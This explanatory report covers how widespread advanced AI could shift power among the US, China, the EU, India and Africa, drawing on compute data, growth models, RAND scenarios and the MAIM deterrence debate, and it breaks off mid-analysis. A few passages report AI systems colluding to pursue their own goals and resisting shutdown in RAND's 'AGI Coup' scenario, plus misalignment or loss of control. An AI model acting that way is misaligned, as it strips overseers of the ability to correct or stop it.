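# The balance of power among the United States, the European Union, China, India and Africa in a world with widespread advanced AI

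## What the balance of power is and where the regions stand

A balance of power is a distribution of power in which no state can impose its will on the other major ones. Historians and diplomats have mostly applied the phrase to armies, territory and wealth. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) affects all of these, because machines that do intellectual work can speed up economic growth and weapons development as well as research. The United States and China currently build most of the leading systems. The European Union is rich but builds few of them, and India and the countries of Africa together have about three billion people but little of the hardware AI runs on. Analysts disagree about how widespread AI would affect relations among these five. Some expect the leader in AI to dominate, some expect the United States and China to hold each other in check, and others expect power to spread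 to whoever uses the technology well.

### Power and its distribution

"Power" can mean control over resources, such as soldiers, factories or computer chips, or control over outcomes, which means getting other states to do what they would otherwise not do. Greater resources do not always bring control over outcomes. The United States had vastly more resources than North Vietnam in the 1960s and still did not get the outcome it fought for. Nearly all statistics on AI concern resources, because people can count them, so a lead in chips or models is only indirect evidence about who would prevail in a dispute.

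Scholars describe an international order by its number of "poles", or leading powers. A unipolar order has one, as in the decade after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, when no other state came near the United States in power. The Cold War order was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union each too strong for the other to overrule. Europe was multipolar after the Congress of Vienna in 1815. Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and France fought some wars with one another but avoided a general war until 1914. A balance of power can exist only when there are at least two poles.

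The United States and China are currently the only two top powers in AI, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He puts the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states in a lower tier of middle powers, which have substantial resources but lack some of what AI requires.

### The AI stack

AI requires minerals, energy, chips, data centres, models, applications and skilled people, a chain of inputs that analysts call the AI stack. A layer of the stack is a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that they can deny it to others. States usually use chokepoints through export controls, rules that ban sales of chips, equipment or model access abroad or require a licence for them.

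Among suppliers of the raw materials for AI hardware, China refines most of the world's rare earths and nearly all of its gallium, while the Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. No country has similar control over energy, since any state can build power stations, though few can build them fast enough. The International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024, according to a Hindi-language explainer by the Indian news outlet ABP Live. The agency expects the United States and China to account for some 80% of the increase.

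The tightest chokepoints are in chips. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, the American company Nvidia designs the chips behind more than 60% of the world's compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures virtually all the leading designs, including Nvidia's. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States are the main makers of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

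American companies dominate the data centres where AI chips run. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI.

American and Chinese companies also build nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. How much of a chokepoint this creates depends on how the companies release them. A company that sells access over the internet can cut a customer off, but not from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, because anyone with the hardware can run it. Both forms of release are common. Stanford HAI found that 45 of 95 notable models in 2025 were released through a programming interface over the internet, the most frequent form, and that unrestricted open weights came second.

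Applications, the products that people and firms use, have no chokepoint, because a hospital or a bank in any country can build on somebody else's model. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, happens through these products. Skilled people are harder to assign to one region. According to Segal, the United States attracts the most talented researchers and China trains close to half of the top tier. ThePrint, citing the AI Index, reports that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country. The United States is attracting fewer people than it did, though. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there is 89% below its 2017 level.

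The seven layers are a simplification. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) split the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and they distinguish positions a country holds through its companies from those it holds through activity on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland have links to nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in the country. Vietnam's own firms have one position, while its territory has four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link is enough to establish that a government controls anything. Private companies have their own interests, and Segal thinks the largest could themselves cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

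No state controls the whole AI stack. Even the United States depends on Taiwanese chip fabrication, Dutch chipmaking machines and Chinese mineral refining. This is one reason so many governments now pursue "sovereign AI", which means controlling enough of the stack to act on their own decisions.

### An equilibrium as a premise

In early 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, offered up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of a hopeful future with artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that performs nearly all intellectual tasks at human level or above, though definitions differ on the exact threshold. *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* set the ground rules: the year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years. In this scenario, a "steady, if uneasy, power equilibrium" exists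 among the United States, China and the EU. South America, Africa and India are gaining influence fast, and the world has avoided major wars and other global catastrophes.

The competition gave entrants all of this as a premise, not a forecast. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, which records 144 teams from 44 countries, states that worldbuilding is not prediction and that contestants could choose improbable scenarios as long as they were believable and consistent. In January 2022 the organisers amended the announcement to explain that the rules were assumptions, meant to make entrants work out how the world might avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives. Entrants had to explain how their world had escaped an AI arms race.

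Several readers of the announcement found the premise hard to accept. One expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a couple of years and power to end up in fewer hands, and concluded that no story following the contest's rules could be plausible. This reasoning depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. An organiser replied that such a rapid takeoff was not guaranteed, and that the contest deliberately changed one thing about the world and kept much of the rest the same.

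Another commenter used arithmetic to argue that the rules were at least consistent. In the example, AI first makes the world economy double in eight years, about 9% growth a year, and later in two. If "AGI" means the AI that exists halfway through the eight-year doubling, the remaining four years and the two-year doubling that follows leave six years before growth becomes explosive. That is enough time for five years of AGI in a recognisable world. The sceptic replied that even this pace would badly disrupt geopolitics. That seems right as far as it goes, since the arithmetic shows there is time for the equilibrium but not why rival governments would keep to it.

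A different complaint about relying on such scenarios is that people asked to describe a good future will assume convenient values for things nobody controls, such as the speed of AI progress. The commenter who raised it compared this to planning for Covid in January 2020 using stories in which the virus was not very infectious.

### Four conditions

In a stable but uneasy equilibrium, the major powers distrust one another, but none would gain by breaking the balance. The contest stipulated such an equilibrium but did not specify what would sustain it. The following conditions are this report's own working test, and the balance would be in danger if any one of them failed.

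1. No state can disarm or coerce the others at acceptable cost.
2. No state expects to become defenceless soon.
3. Each state gains more from the arrangement than from breaking it.
4. The arrangement can absorb accidents and crises.

A state able to disarm or coerce all the others would have a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overrule them with losses it would accept. Nuclear powers have guarded against this mainly through second-strike capability, which is the ability to survive a first attack and retaliate.

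Fear of future weakness can upset a balance that is sound today. Suppose a state has a one-half chance of winning a war now, but will have only a one-fifth chance in three years because a rival's AI is improving faster. If the whole stake is worth 1 and the state's losses from fighting are 0.1, fighting now is worth 0.4 to it, whereas in three years the rival could avoid war by offering it as little as 0.1. The rival may promise more, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger, which is known as a commitment problem. German generals reasoned in roughly this way about Russia before 1914, expecting its army and railways to outgrow their own within a few years.

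Trade is one of the things states gain from an arrangement, and some of it comes from the AI supply chain, because China wants foreign chips and memory and the United States wants refined minerals. Both also have a motive to reduce this dependence, so trade may do less to support the arrangement over time. There is also a risk of accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 although neither wanted one, and the following year they set up a direct line between their capitals.

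### The five regions in figures

How the regions compare depends a good deal on what one counts. In the table, output and population are rounded 2025 estimates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the United Nations (UN), with output at market exchange rates. The American and Chinese shares of compute are from Epoch AI, as of October 2026. The European share comes from a chart in the bank MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026). The Indian share is the least reliable number in the table because it comes from a news explainer by ABP Live. The investment figures come from two incompatible counts. One is from the AI Index, as reported by the technology news site The Next Web (2026). The other is from a page by the broker Angel One, *India’s Share of Global AI Funding Stands at 0.6% in 2025* (2026), which uses data from the research company CB Insights. A dash means that there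 is no comparable figure, not that the figure is zero.

| Measure | United States | China | EU | India | Africa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world output, 2025 | about 26% | about 17% | about 18% | 3–4% | 2–3% | IMF |
| Population, 2025 | 0.35 billion | 1.42 billion | 0.45 billion | 1.46 billion | 1.55 billion | UN |
| Share of known AI compute | 72% (since 2022) | about 10% (since 2022) | under 5% (2025–26) | 1.6% (2026) | – | Epoch AI; MUFG; ABP Live |
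| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1 | – | – | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment, 2025 (AI Index) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | – | – | – | The Next Web |
| Private AI funding, 2025 (CB Insights) | $188.8 billion | – | $21.1 billion (all Europe) | $1.34 billion | – | Angel One |

Output at market exchange rates leaves out differences in price levels. Adjusting for them puts China's output above that of the United States and more than doubles India's share. Population figures leave out age, schooling and access to electricity, all of which affect what a country can do with AI.

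The compute shares need the most careful reading. MUFG's chart has the United States at 75% and China at 15%, in line with what Epoch AI found for large chip clusters in May 2025, so the European figure belongs to a different series from the other two. China's 15% then and 10% now also come from different series, so they don't show a measured decline. China's share rises to 18% if chips are counted instead of their performance, because China relies on weaker chips, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. When compute is counted by owner, Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

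Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median figure would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on China as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems.

Capacity can also go unused. India's domestic compute is largely idle despite subsidised rates, according to Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (October 2026). The world map of data centres in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* has no data for many African countries. All these shares also go out of date quickly. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and at that pace a region that added none for a year would lose about 70% of its share.

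The models row comes from an incomplete list that Epoch AI's staff curate by hand, choosing models for technical advance, historical importance or citations. The EU's single entry is French, and the other European one is British. The regions on Stanford HAI's chart add up to 89 of the world's 95 models, so India may have built some even though it is not on the chart. Comparisons between years are even less reliable. The Next Web reports that China's count doubled from 15 in 2024, but Stanford HAI writes that releases fell in every major region in 2025. This is probably because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the list, so last year's edition and this year's do not match. Europe also stands low by another measure. Keynes, in *Where is Europe’s AI boom?*, finds one European model among the top 64 large language models.

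Private investment is the measure most likely to mislead about China because it leaves out much of the state-directed money. Stanford HAI estimates that government guidance funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that would be about $8 billion a year, which would narrow the gap with the United States but come nowhere near closing it. The two counts of American investment also differ by almost $100 billion for the same year because they define it differently, so comparing an AI Index figure for one region with a CB Insights figure for another would be meaningless.

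Despite these faults, the table clearly shows that the United States' share of compute is nearly three times its share of world output. China's share of compute is a little over half its share of output, India's is perhaps half, and the EU's is less than a third. The contest's trio of the United States, the EU and China is a fair description of the world economy, where the three are comparable in size, but in AI the EU is much further behind.

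The columns also represent different kinds of political entity. The EU is a union of 27 states with limited powers. It decides on trade and competition and regulates much of its common market, but its members keep their own armies and most of their taxes, and each has a veto over most of foreign policy. For example, the Dutch government, not the EU, grants or refuses export licences for ASML's machines, which are Europe's strongest source of leverage in the AI stack.

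Africa has 54 UN member states, and the African Union has far less authority over its members than the EU has. The Congolese government, for example, sets the terms on which the country's cobalt is exported. Liu and Turobov profile only three African countries, Algeria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa, and their positions in the supply chain are largely unrelated. India has nearly as many people as all of Africa, but it has a single army, central bank and foreign policy.

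## The view that the leader in AI will dominate

The United States has a far larger share of AI compute than of world output. Some analysts expect American wealth and military strength to catch up with the American lead in AI, until no other state can resist the United States and there is no balance of power left. The same reasoning would apply to China if it took the lead.

### How a lead would become dominance

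The argument starts with AI systems that are good enough to do AI research. A company can run many copies of such a system day and night, so research speeds up wherever this happens first. The better systems that result do research even faster, and the leader pulls away from rivals still working at closer to human speed. Before anyone catches up, the leader uses its systems to develop weapons, run factories and influence opinion abroad. The leader would have the best AI without dominating if any of these steps failed, for example because rivals could copy the results within weeks or because better AI did little for an army.

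Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this view in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth technology, which he treats as a lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could be just as decisive.

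The comparison depends heavily on how much AI speeds up progress. If a century of progress takes a decade, a lead of two to three years is worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, similar to the technological gap in the Gulf War. At that pace, a lead of four months is worth a little over three years. For four months to be worth 20 years, military technology would have to advance 60 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might still be enough, because a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. He even expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces, but *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND, treats AGI's effect on the nuclear balance as an open question.

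Aschenbrenner also expects automated labour to raise economic growth, plausibly to tens of percent a year. An economy that grows by 30% a year is nearly 14 times as large after a decade, compared with about a third larger at 3% a year.

Others have made similar claims with less detail. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, compares a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A commentary on it, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that it does not explain precisely how this dominance would work in practice. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a similar criticism of American policy, which came to centre on the fear that China would reach AGI first and gain unspecified advantages.

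US official bodies have mostly written about leading in AI, which is a weaker aim than being able to overrule every other state. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Think tanks sometimes go further. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan*, for instance, promises the leading nations "decisive geopolitical advantages".

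### What a fixed delay is worth

A lead that stays the same in months can still grow in importance. Suppose AI capability doubles every D months, and the follower reaches each level L months after the leader. In those L months the leader's capability doubles another L/D times, so at any moment the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. The table uses a lag of four months.

| Doubling time (D) | Leader's advantage (L = 4 months) |
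|---|---|
| 7 months | about 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

In every row of the table, the follower takes the same path as the leader four months later. The leader's advantage grows down the table only because more progress happens in those four months. The four-month lag is an assumption, though Epoch AI also measures the American lead over China in months. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), cites estimates that AI software currently takes about six months to double in effectiveness and might take one or two months if AI did the research. With a four-month lag, this would raise the leader's advantage from about 1.6 times to between 4 and 16 times.

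These ratios measure AI capability, not national power. A country whose AI is 16 times as capable on some index does not have 16 times as many ships or 16 times the influence over its neighbours. It also can't deploy its newest designs immediately. If AI capability doubles every month and a missile takes two years to build, the finished missile uses a design from 24 doublings earlier.

### Whether an economic lead would compound

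Military conquest is not the only possible route to dominance. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, considers whether the leader could simply become much richer than everyone else. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn output into more labour by building more of them. In Davidson's simplified model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, which gives

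Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the country's starting output and k is a constant. An economy twice as large begins by growing twice as fast, so the largest country ends up producing nearly everything.

Trade complicates the view that the leader in AI will dominate, because countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and a bloc of all other countries would outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar increase would give the United States about 70%.

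Davidson is more worried about copying. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods partly because they could adopt technologies that others had already invented. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to Germany, which has factories and skilled workers, and the robots those factories made would be in Germany. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to stop American companies from making many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The essay is speculative, as he says, but his condition is useful because one can observe whether governments are meeting it. Export controls on chips are a start, but they fall far short of a ban on selling AI services to Germany.

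Sytsma similarly distinguishes leads that fade from leads that grow. In his model, better technology leads to wider use of AI, and wider use produces experience that improves the technology. But gaps in both technology and use also shrink as the follower catches up. If hardware is plentiful and both gaps tend to shrink by themselves, a lead fades when the product of the two rates of shrinkage exceeds the product of the two feedback strengths.

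His illustrative cases fall far to either side of this line. In the "scaling wall", both gaps fade at a rate of 0.25 a year and the feedback strengths are 0.05 and 0.1. The fading rates multiply to 0.0625 and the feedback strengths to 0.005, so the follower returns to parity. In the "development flywheel", both fading rates are 0.2 and both feedback strengths are 0.9, giving products of 0.04 and 0.81. The lead grows enormously over 20 years, even though an AI worker is only about as productive as a person and the technology does not directly improve itself. Recursive self-improvement can therefore lead to economic dominance in the model, but it isn't necessary.

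Nobody knows the feedback strengths. Sytsma has no historical data for them and lets them range from 0 to 1 in his simulations. He also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that it works as its owners intend. The model still shows that a temporary lead can become permanent under assumptions that are not obviously absurd. It also suggests that a follower gains much more by responding early than by waiting until the gap is large. This gives a state that fears falling behind a reason to act at once, which threatens an uneasy equilibrium.

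### RAND's eight scenarios

Growth models leave out most of politics. In the RAND study *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (July 2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues used scenarios instead. They reviewed the literature, drafted possible futures, discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. The eight scenarios differ in who gains and in whether one actor leads AGI development or several compete closely.

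| AGI development | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The scenario "The New '90s" applies the dominance view to the United States. In it, AI favours attackers, for example by finding security flaws more easily than it fixes them, so the US government takes direct control of development. Other countries are more than a year behind in building comparable systems and years behind in using them. The United States decides who gets access. The scenario assumes that the United States depends far less on foreign suppliers than other countries do, which is hard to reconcile with its present gaps in the AI stack.

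In the "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario, China becomes dominant as much by adopting AI as by inventing it. It spreads AI through its economy and sells surveillance systems and infrastructure to countries in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. AI also gives China's rulers accurate information that frightened subordinates would withhold. Meanwhile, unemployment, disinformation and unrest weaken the United States. Experts consulted for an earlier RAND exercise, *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), had a similar view. They thought China was unlikely to overtake the United States in breakthroughs but might be better at building AI into its workflows and weapons. If so, the United States could lead in inventing AI while China leads in using it.

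In RAND's "Cold War 2" scenario, no state dominates. AGI remains so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, and the United States and China develop roughly equal systems even though each tries to deny the other the inputs needed to build them. RAND counts this outcome as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. The two powers compete for influence over other countries, and autonomous drones and ships around Taiwan raise the risk of an accidental war.

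In the scenario "The AGI Coup", the leading developers lose control of their systems. A few companies rush to build AGI, and armies come to rely on it. The systems cooperate to pursue their own goals, and people can no longer switch them off. No state gains power by leading the race. Pavel and colleagues do not try to work out how such a takeover would happen, and they describe parts of the scenario as highly speculative.

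The paper concludes that the degree of centralisation is perhaps the most important factor in how AGI affects geopolitics. Its table gives little support for this, because each of the four outcomes appears under both centralised and decentralised development. A single leading developer could leave the United States dominant, China dominant or neither in control, or it could provoke a war. Centralisation affects how power shifts, but who gains must depend on other factors, such as whether the technology favours attack or whether its builders can control it.

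The study has other limits, most of which Pavel and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the eight scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood, so the scenarios are not forecasts. The list is incomplete, and it may overemphasize technical matters because most interviewees were AI experts. The study also has no separate column for a world in which the United States and China both gain in proportion, the outcome most like an uneasy equilibrium. Pavel and colleagues considered this outcome but folded it into the first two columns because they expected one side usually to gain more.

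### From capability to power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), challenges the last step of the dominance argument. Stokes supposes that AGI exists or soon will, and says that building it would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. The state would still have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them cost-effectively compared with other methods. These efforts might sometimes fail.

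He describes five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance between the two countries. One is faster economic growth and greater productive capacity. By his test, AGI has to raise output by more than the chips and electricity cost, and the new factories still need materials and customers. Another is influence over the world's information. AI may produce persuasive material cheaply, but governments can block foreign services, as China already does on a large scale. A third is new military capabilities, which matter only once an army has tested them, built them in numbers and learned to use them.

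The remaining two mechanisms could weaken the leader. Large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, would probably hurt the country that trusted them most. AGI could also have political effects at home. For example, if many people lost their jobs within a few years, the state might have little capacity left to dominate others. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion society against such effects.

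Stokes also divides the rivalry into four phases:

1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is on the cusp of AGI.
3. One state has AGI and the other does not.
4. Both states have AGI.

Analysts disagree on whether the United States and China have begun a race to AGI. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a commentary on a Chinese military text, reports that most experts do not think China is pursuing AGI and notes that its AI plan of August 2025 puts adoption first. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* disagrees and quotes Xi Jinping urging the Politburo in April 2025 to "win the advantage" in AI. Stokes argues that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley.

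With a fixed lag of four months, a state could exploit sole possession of AGI for only four months, unless it used AGI to hold its rival back. Each phase also has political limits, since a state on the cusp of AGI might provoke an attack and a state without it can try to steal it. Stokes wants the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China, and to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. He also warns that if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight, the phases may blur together and a government might not know which one it was in.

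People who expect dominance can reply that most of these limits work too slowly to matter. One reader of Davidson's essay argues in a comment on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, that people leak, spy and copy at human speed. If China advanced at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers would still need about as long as before to take apart a Chinese product and learn how to make it. If the doubling time fell from seven months to one, the follower would have to cut its lag from four months to about 17 days to keep the leader's advantage from growing beyond 1.5 times.

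This reply is good against ordinary copying but weaker against theft, because whoever steals a finished model's parameters doesn't have to develop the model. Aschenbrenner himself thought China could do this unless American laboratories became much more secure, and could then use the stolen system to speed up its own research. The leader also needs time to build factories and test weapons before it can use most of its advantage. Cyberattacks require much less building and testing, and superhuman hacking is Aschenbrenner's first example of how a lead of only months could be decisive.

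## The view that the United States and China will hold each other in check

If a lead in AI could give one state a decisive advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to stop it before it gains one. Some analysts therefore expect a bipolar order, maintained largely by fear, in which neither the United States nor China dominates. They think each can wreck or delay the other's most ambitious AI projects and that, because both know this, they will settle for staying roughly level.

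### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents the best-known version of this view, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff between two states that could each retaliate after a nuclear attack.

The argument builds on much of the dominance view. An American project that could produce superintelligence would be dangerous for China whether or not the Americans kept control of it. If the project succeeded and they kept control, China might be unable to resist the United States. If they lost control, the system could threaten China as much as the United States. Sabotaging the project early would therefore look better to China than facing the finished system. American leaders would reason the same way about a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect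 each government to foresee the other's reasoning and hold back from a bid for dominance.

They particularly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research and development, beyond today's use of AI to assist human researchers. A state that saw its rival approaching a recursion would escalate in steps. It might begin with covert sabotage that degrades a training run, move to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. At each step the rival would have a chance to stop or negotiate.

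The United States and China can hold each other in check only if each can see roughly how far the other has got. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and they want governments to add inspections of data centres and ways to verify where chips are. Sarah Kreps, writing in RAND's 2025 collection on the AGI race, is less confident about what a government would know. She argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge one another, and she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage says speed is itself the danger because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security.

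Each side must also be able to disrupt the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is currently easy because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Michael Mazarr of RAND disagrees, arguing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both claims could be true, since ruining one training run is much easier than destroying a country's whole AI industry. But in that case, sabotage would delay the rival by perhaps some months, and the saboteur would have to keep repeating it with the rival now on guard.

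The means of disrupting a rival's AI projects may also change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what would happen if better surveillance and security made these projects very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack. Deterrence would then depend on threatening missile strikes, which would make it dangerously unstable. A government that feared its rival's progress would no longer have milder options and would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing another great power.

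### Would the threat deter anyone?

Even a state that believes the threat might race anyway, as Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued in a RAND commentary of March 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that halting a programme is about as bad for a state as suffering an attack on it, because the state loses the programme either way.

A small calculation shows how serious this is. Let V be the value of winning the race, p the chance that sabotage stops the project, and C any further loss that sabotage inflicts. A state that halts gets 0, while a state that races can expect

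(1 − p)V − pC.

If the further loss, C, is zero, racing beats halting unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works nine times out of ten, it deters racing only when C exceeds about 11 for a prize worth 100, or about 111 for a prize worth 1,000. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* similarly argues that an enormous or even infinite payoff would tempt states into aggressive or pre-emptive action.

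Hendrycks and Khoja give two answers. The first is that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and that refusing all demands for transparency would reveal its intentions and give its rivals grounds for harsher measures. Both effects raise C in the calculation. The second is that MAIM can be useful without stopping the race, because if rivals threaten sabotage mainly against autonomous AI research, a developer has a reason to choose less risky methods. This answer is more modest than the original claim, since it leaves open whether deterrence would keep the two powers level.

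Timing is another problem. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, so a rival would see it too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if it turned out to be shorter. But the need to act early makes false alarms more likely. Rehman and his co-authors feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Jason Ross Arnold likewise argues that states observe one another's progress poorly and that capabilities could jump suddenly.

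Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but attribute them to the race rather than to MAIM. They argue that if superintelligence threatens a rival's survival, the rival will consider sabotage with or without a doctrine, and that it is better for both sides to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack. They don't think the limits have to be exact. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is persuasive if leaders already see superintelligence as a threat to their countries' survival. Mazarr doubts that they do. He finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as inventing it. If he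 is right, a public doctrine of sabotage could create the fear it is meant to manage.

In an April 2025 blog post, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether either country could get a decisive lead, given that the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into a large one very quickly. Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that MAIM could match the reliability of nuclear retaliation, since a victim may not know who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply more convincingly that MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds rather than on punishment afterwards, so a developer who expects sabotage may hold back even if it could never prove who was responsible.

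This difference from nuclear deterrence also has a drawback, because stability under MAIM depends on first strikes that work. The Cold War, Mazarr argues, was stable because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, so neither gained by attacking.

### Root's games

Game theory offers a way to check whether two rational rivals would end up in such a balance. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a series of games, starting with a prisoner's dilemma played once. In this thought experiment, developed at RAND in the 1950s, two partners in crime can each betray the other or stay silent (RAND, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025).

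The payoffs below are invented for illustration and are not Root's. Each state gains 3 from AI if neither sabotages the other. Sabotage subtracts 3 from the victim's payoff and adds 1 to the saboteur's, because the saboteur's relative position improves. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
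| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Root's first game, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. In a hypothetical example with the same structure, if China cooperates, the United States gets 4 points by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

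Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce. If a state that sabotages alone in the example gets such a weapon, and its payoff is therefore 10 instead of 4, its gain from betraying a cooperative rival rises from 1 to 7.

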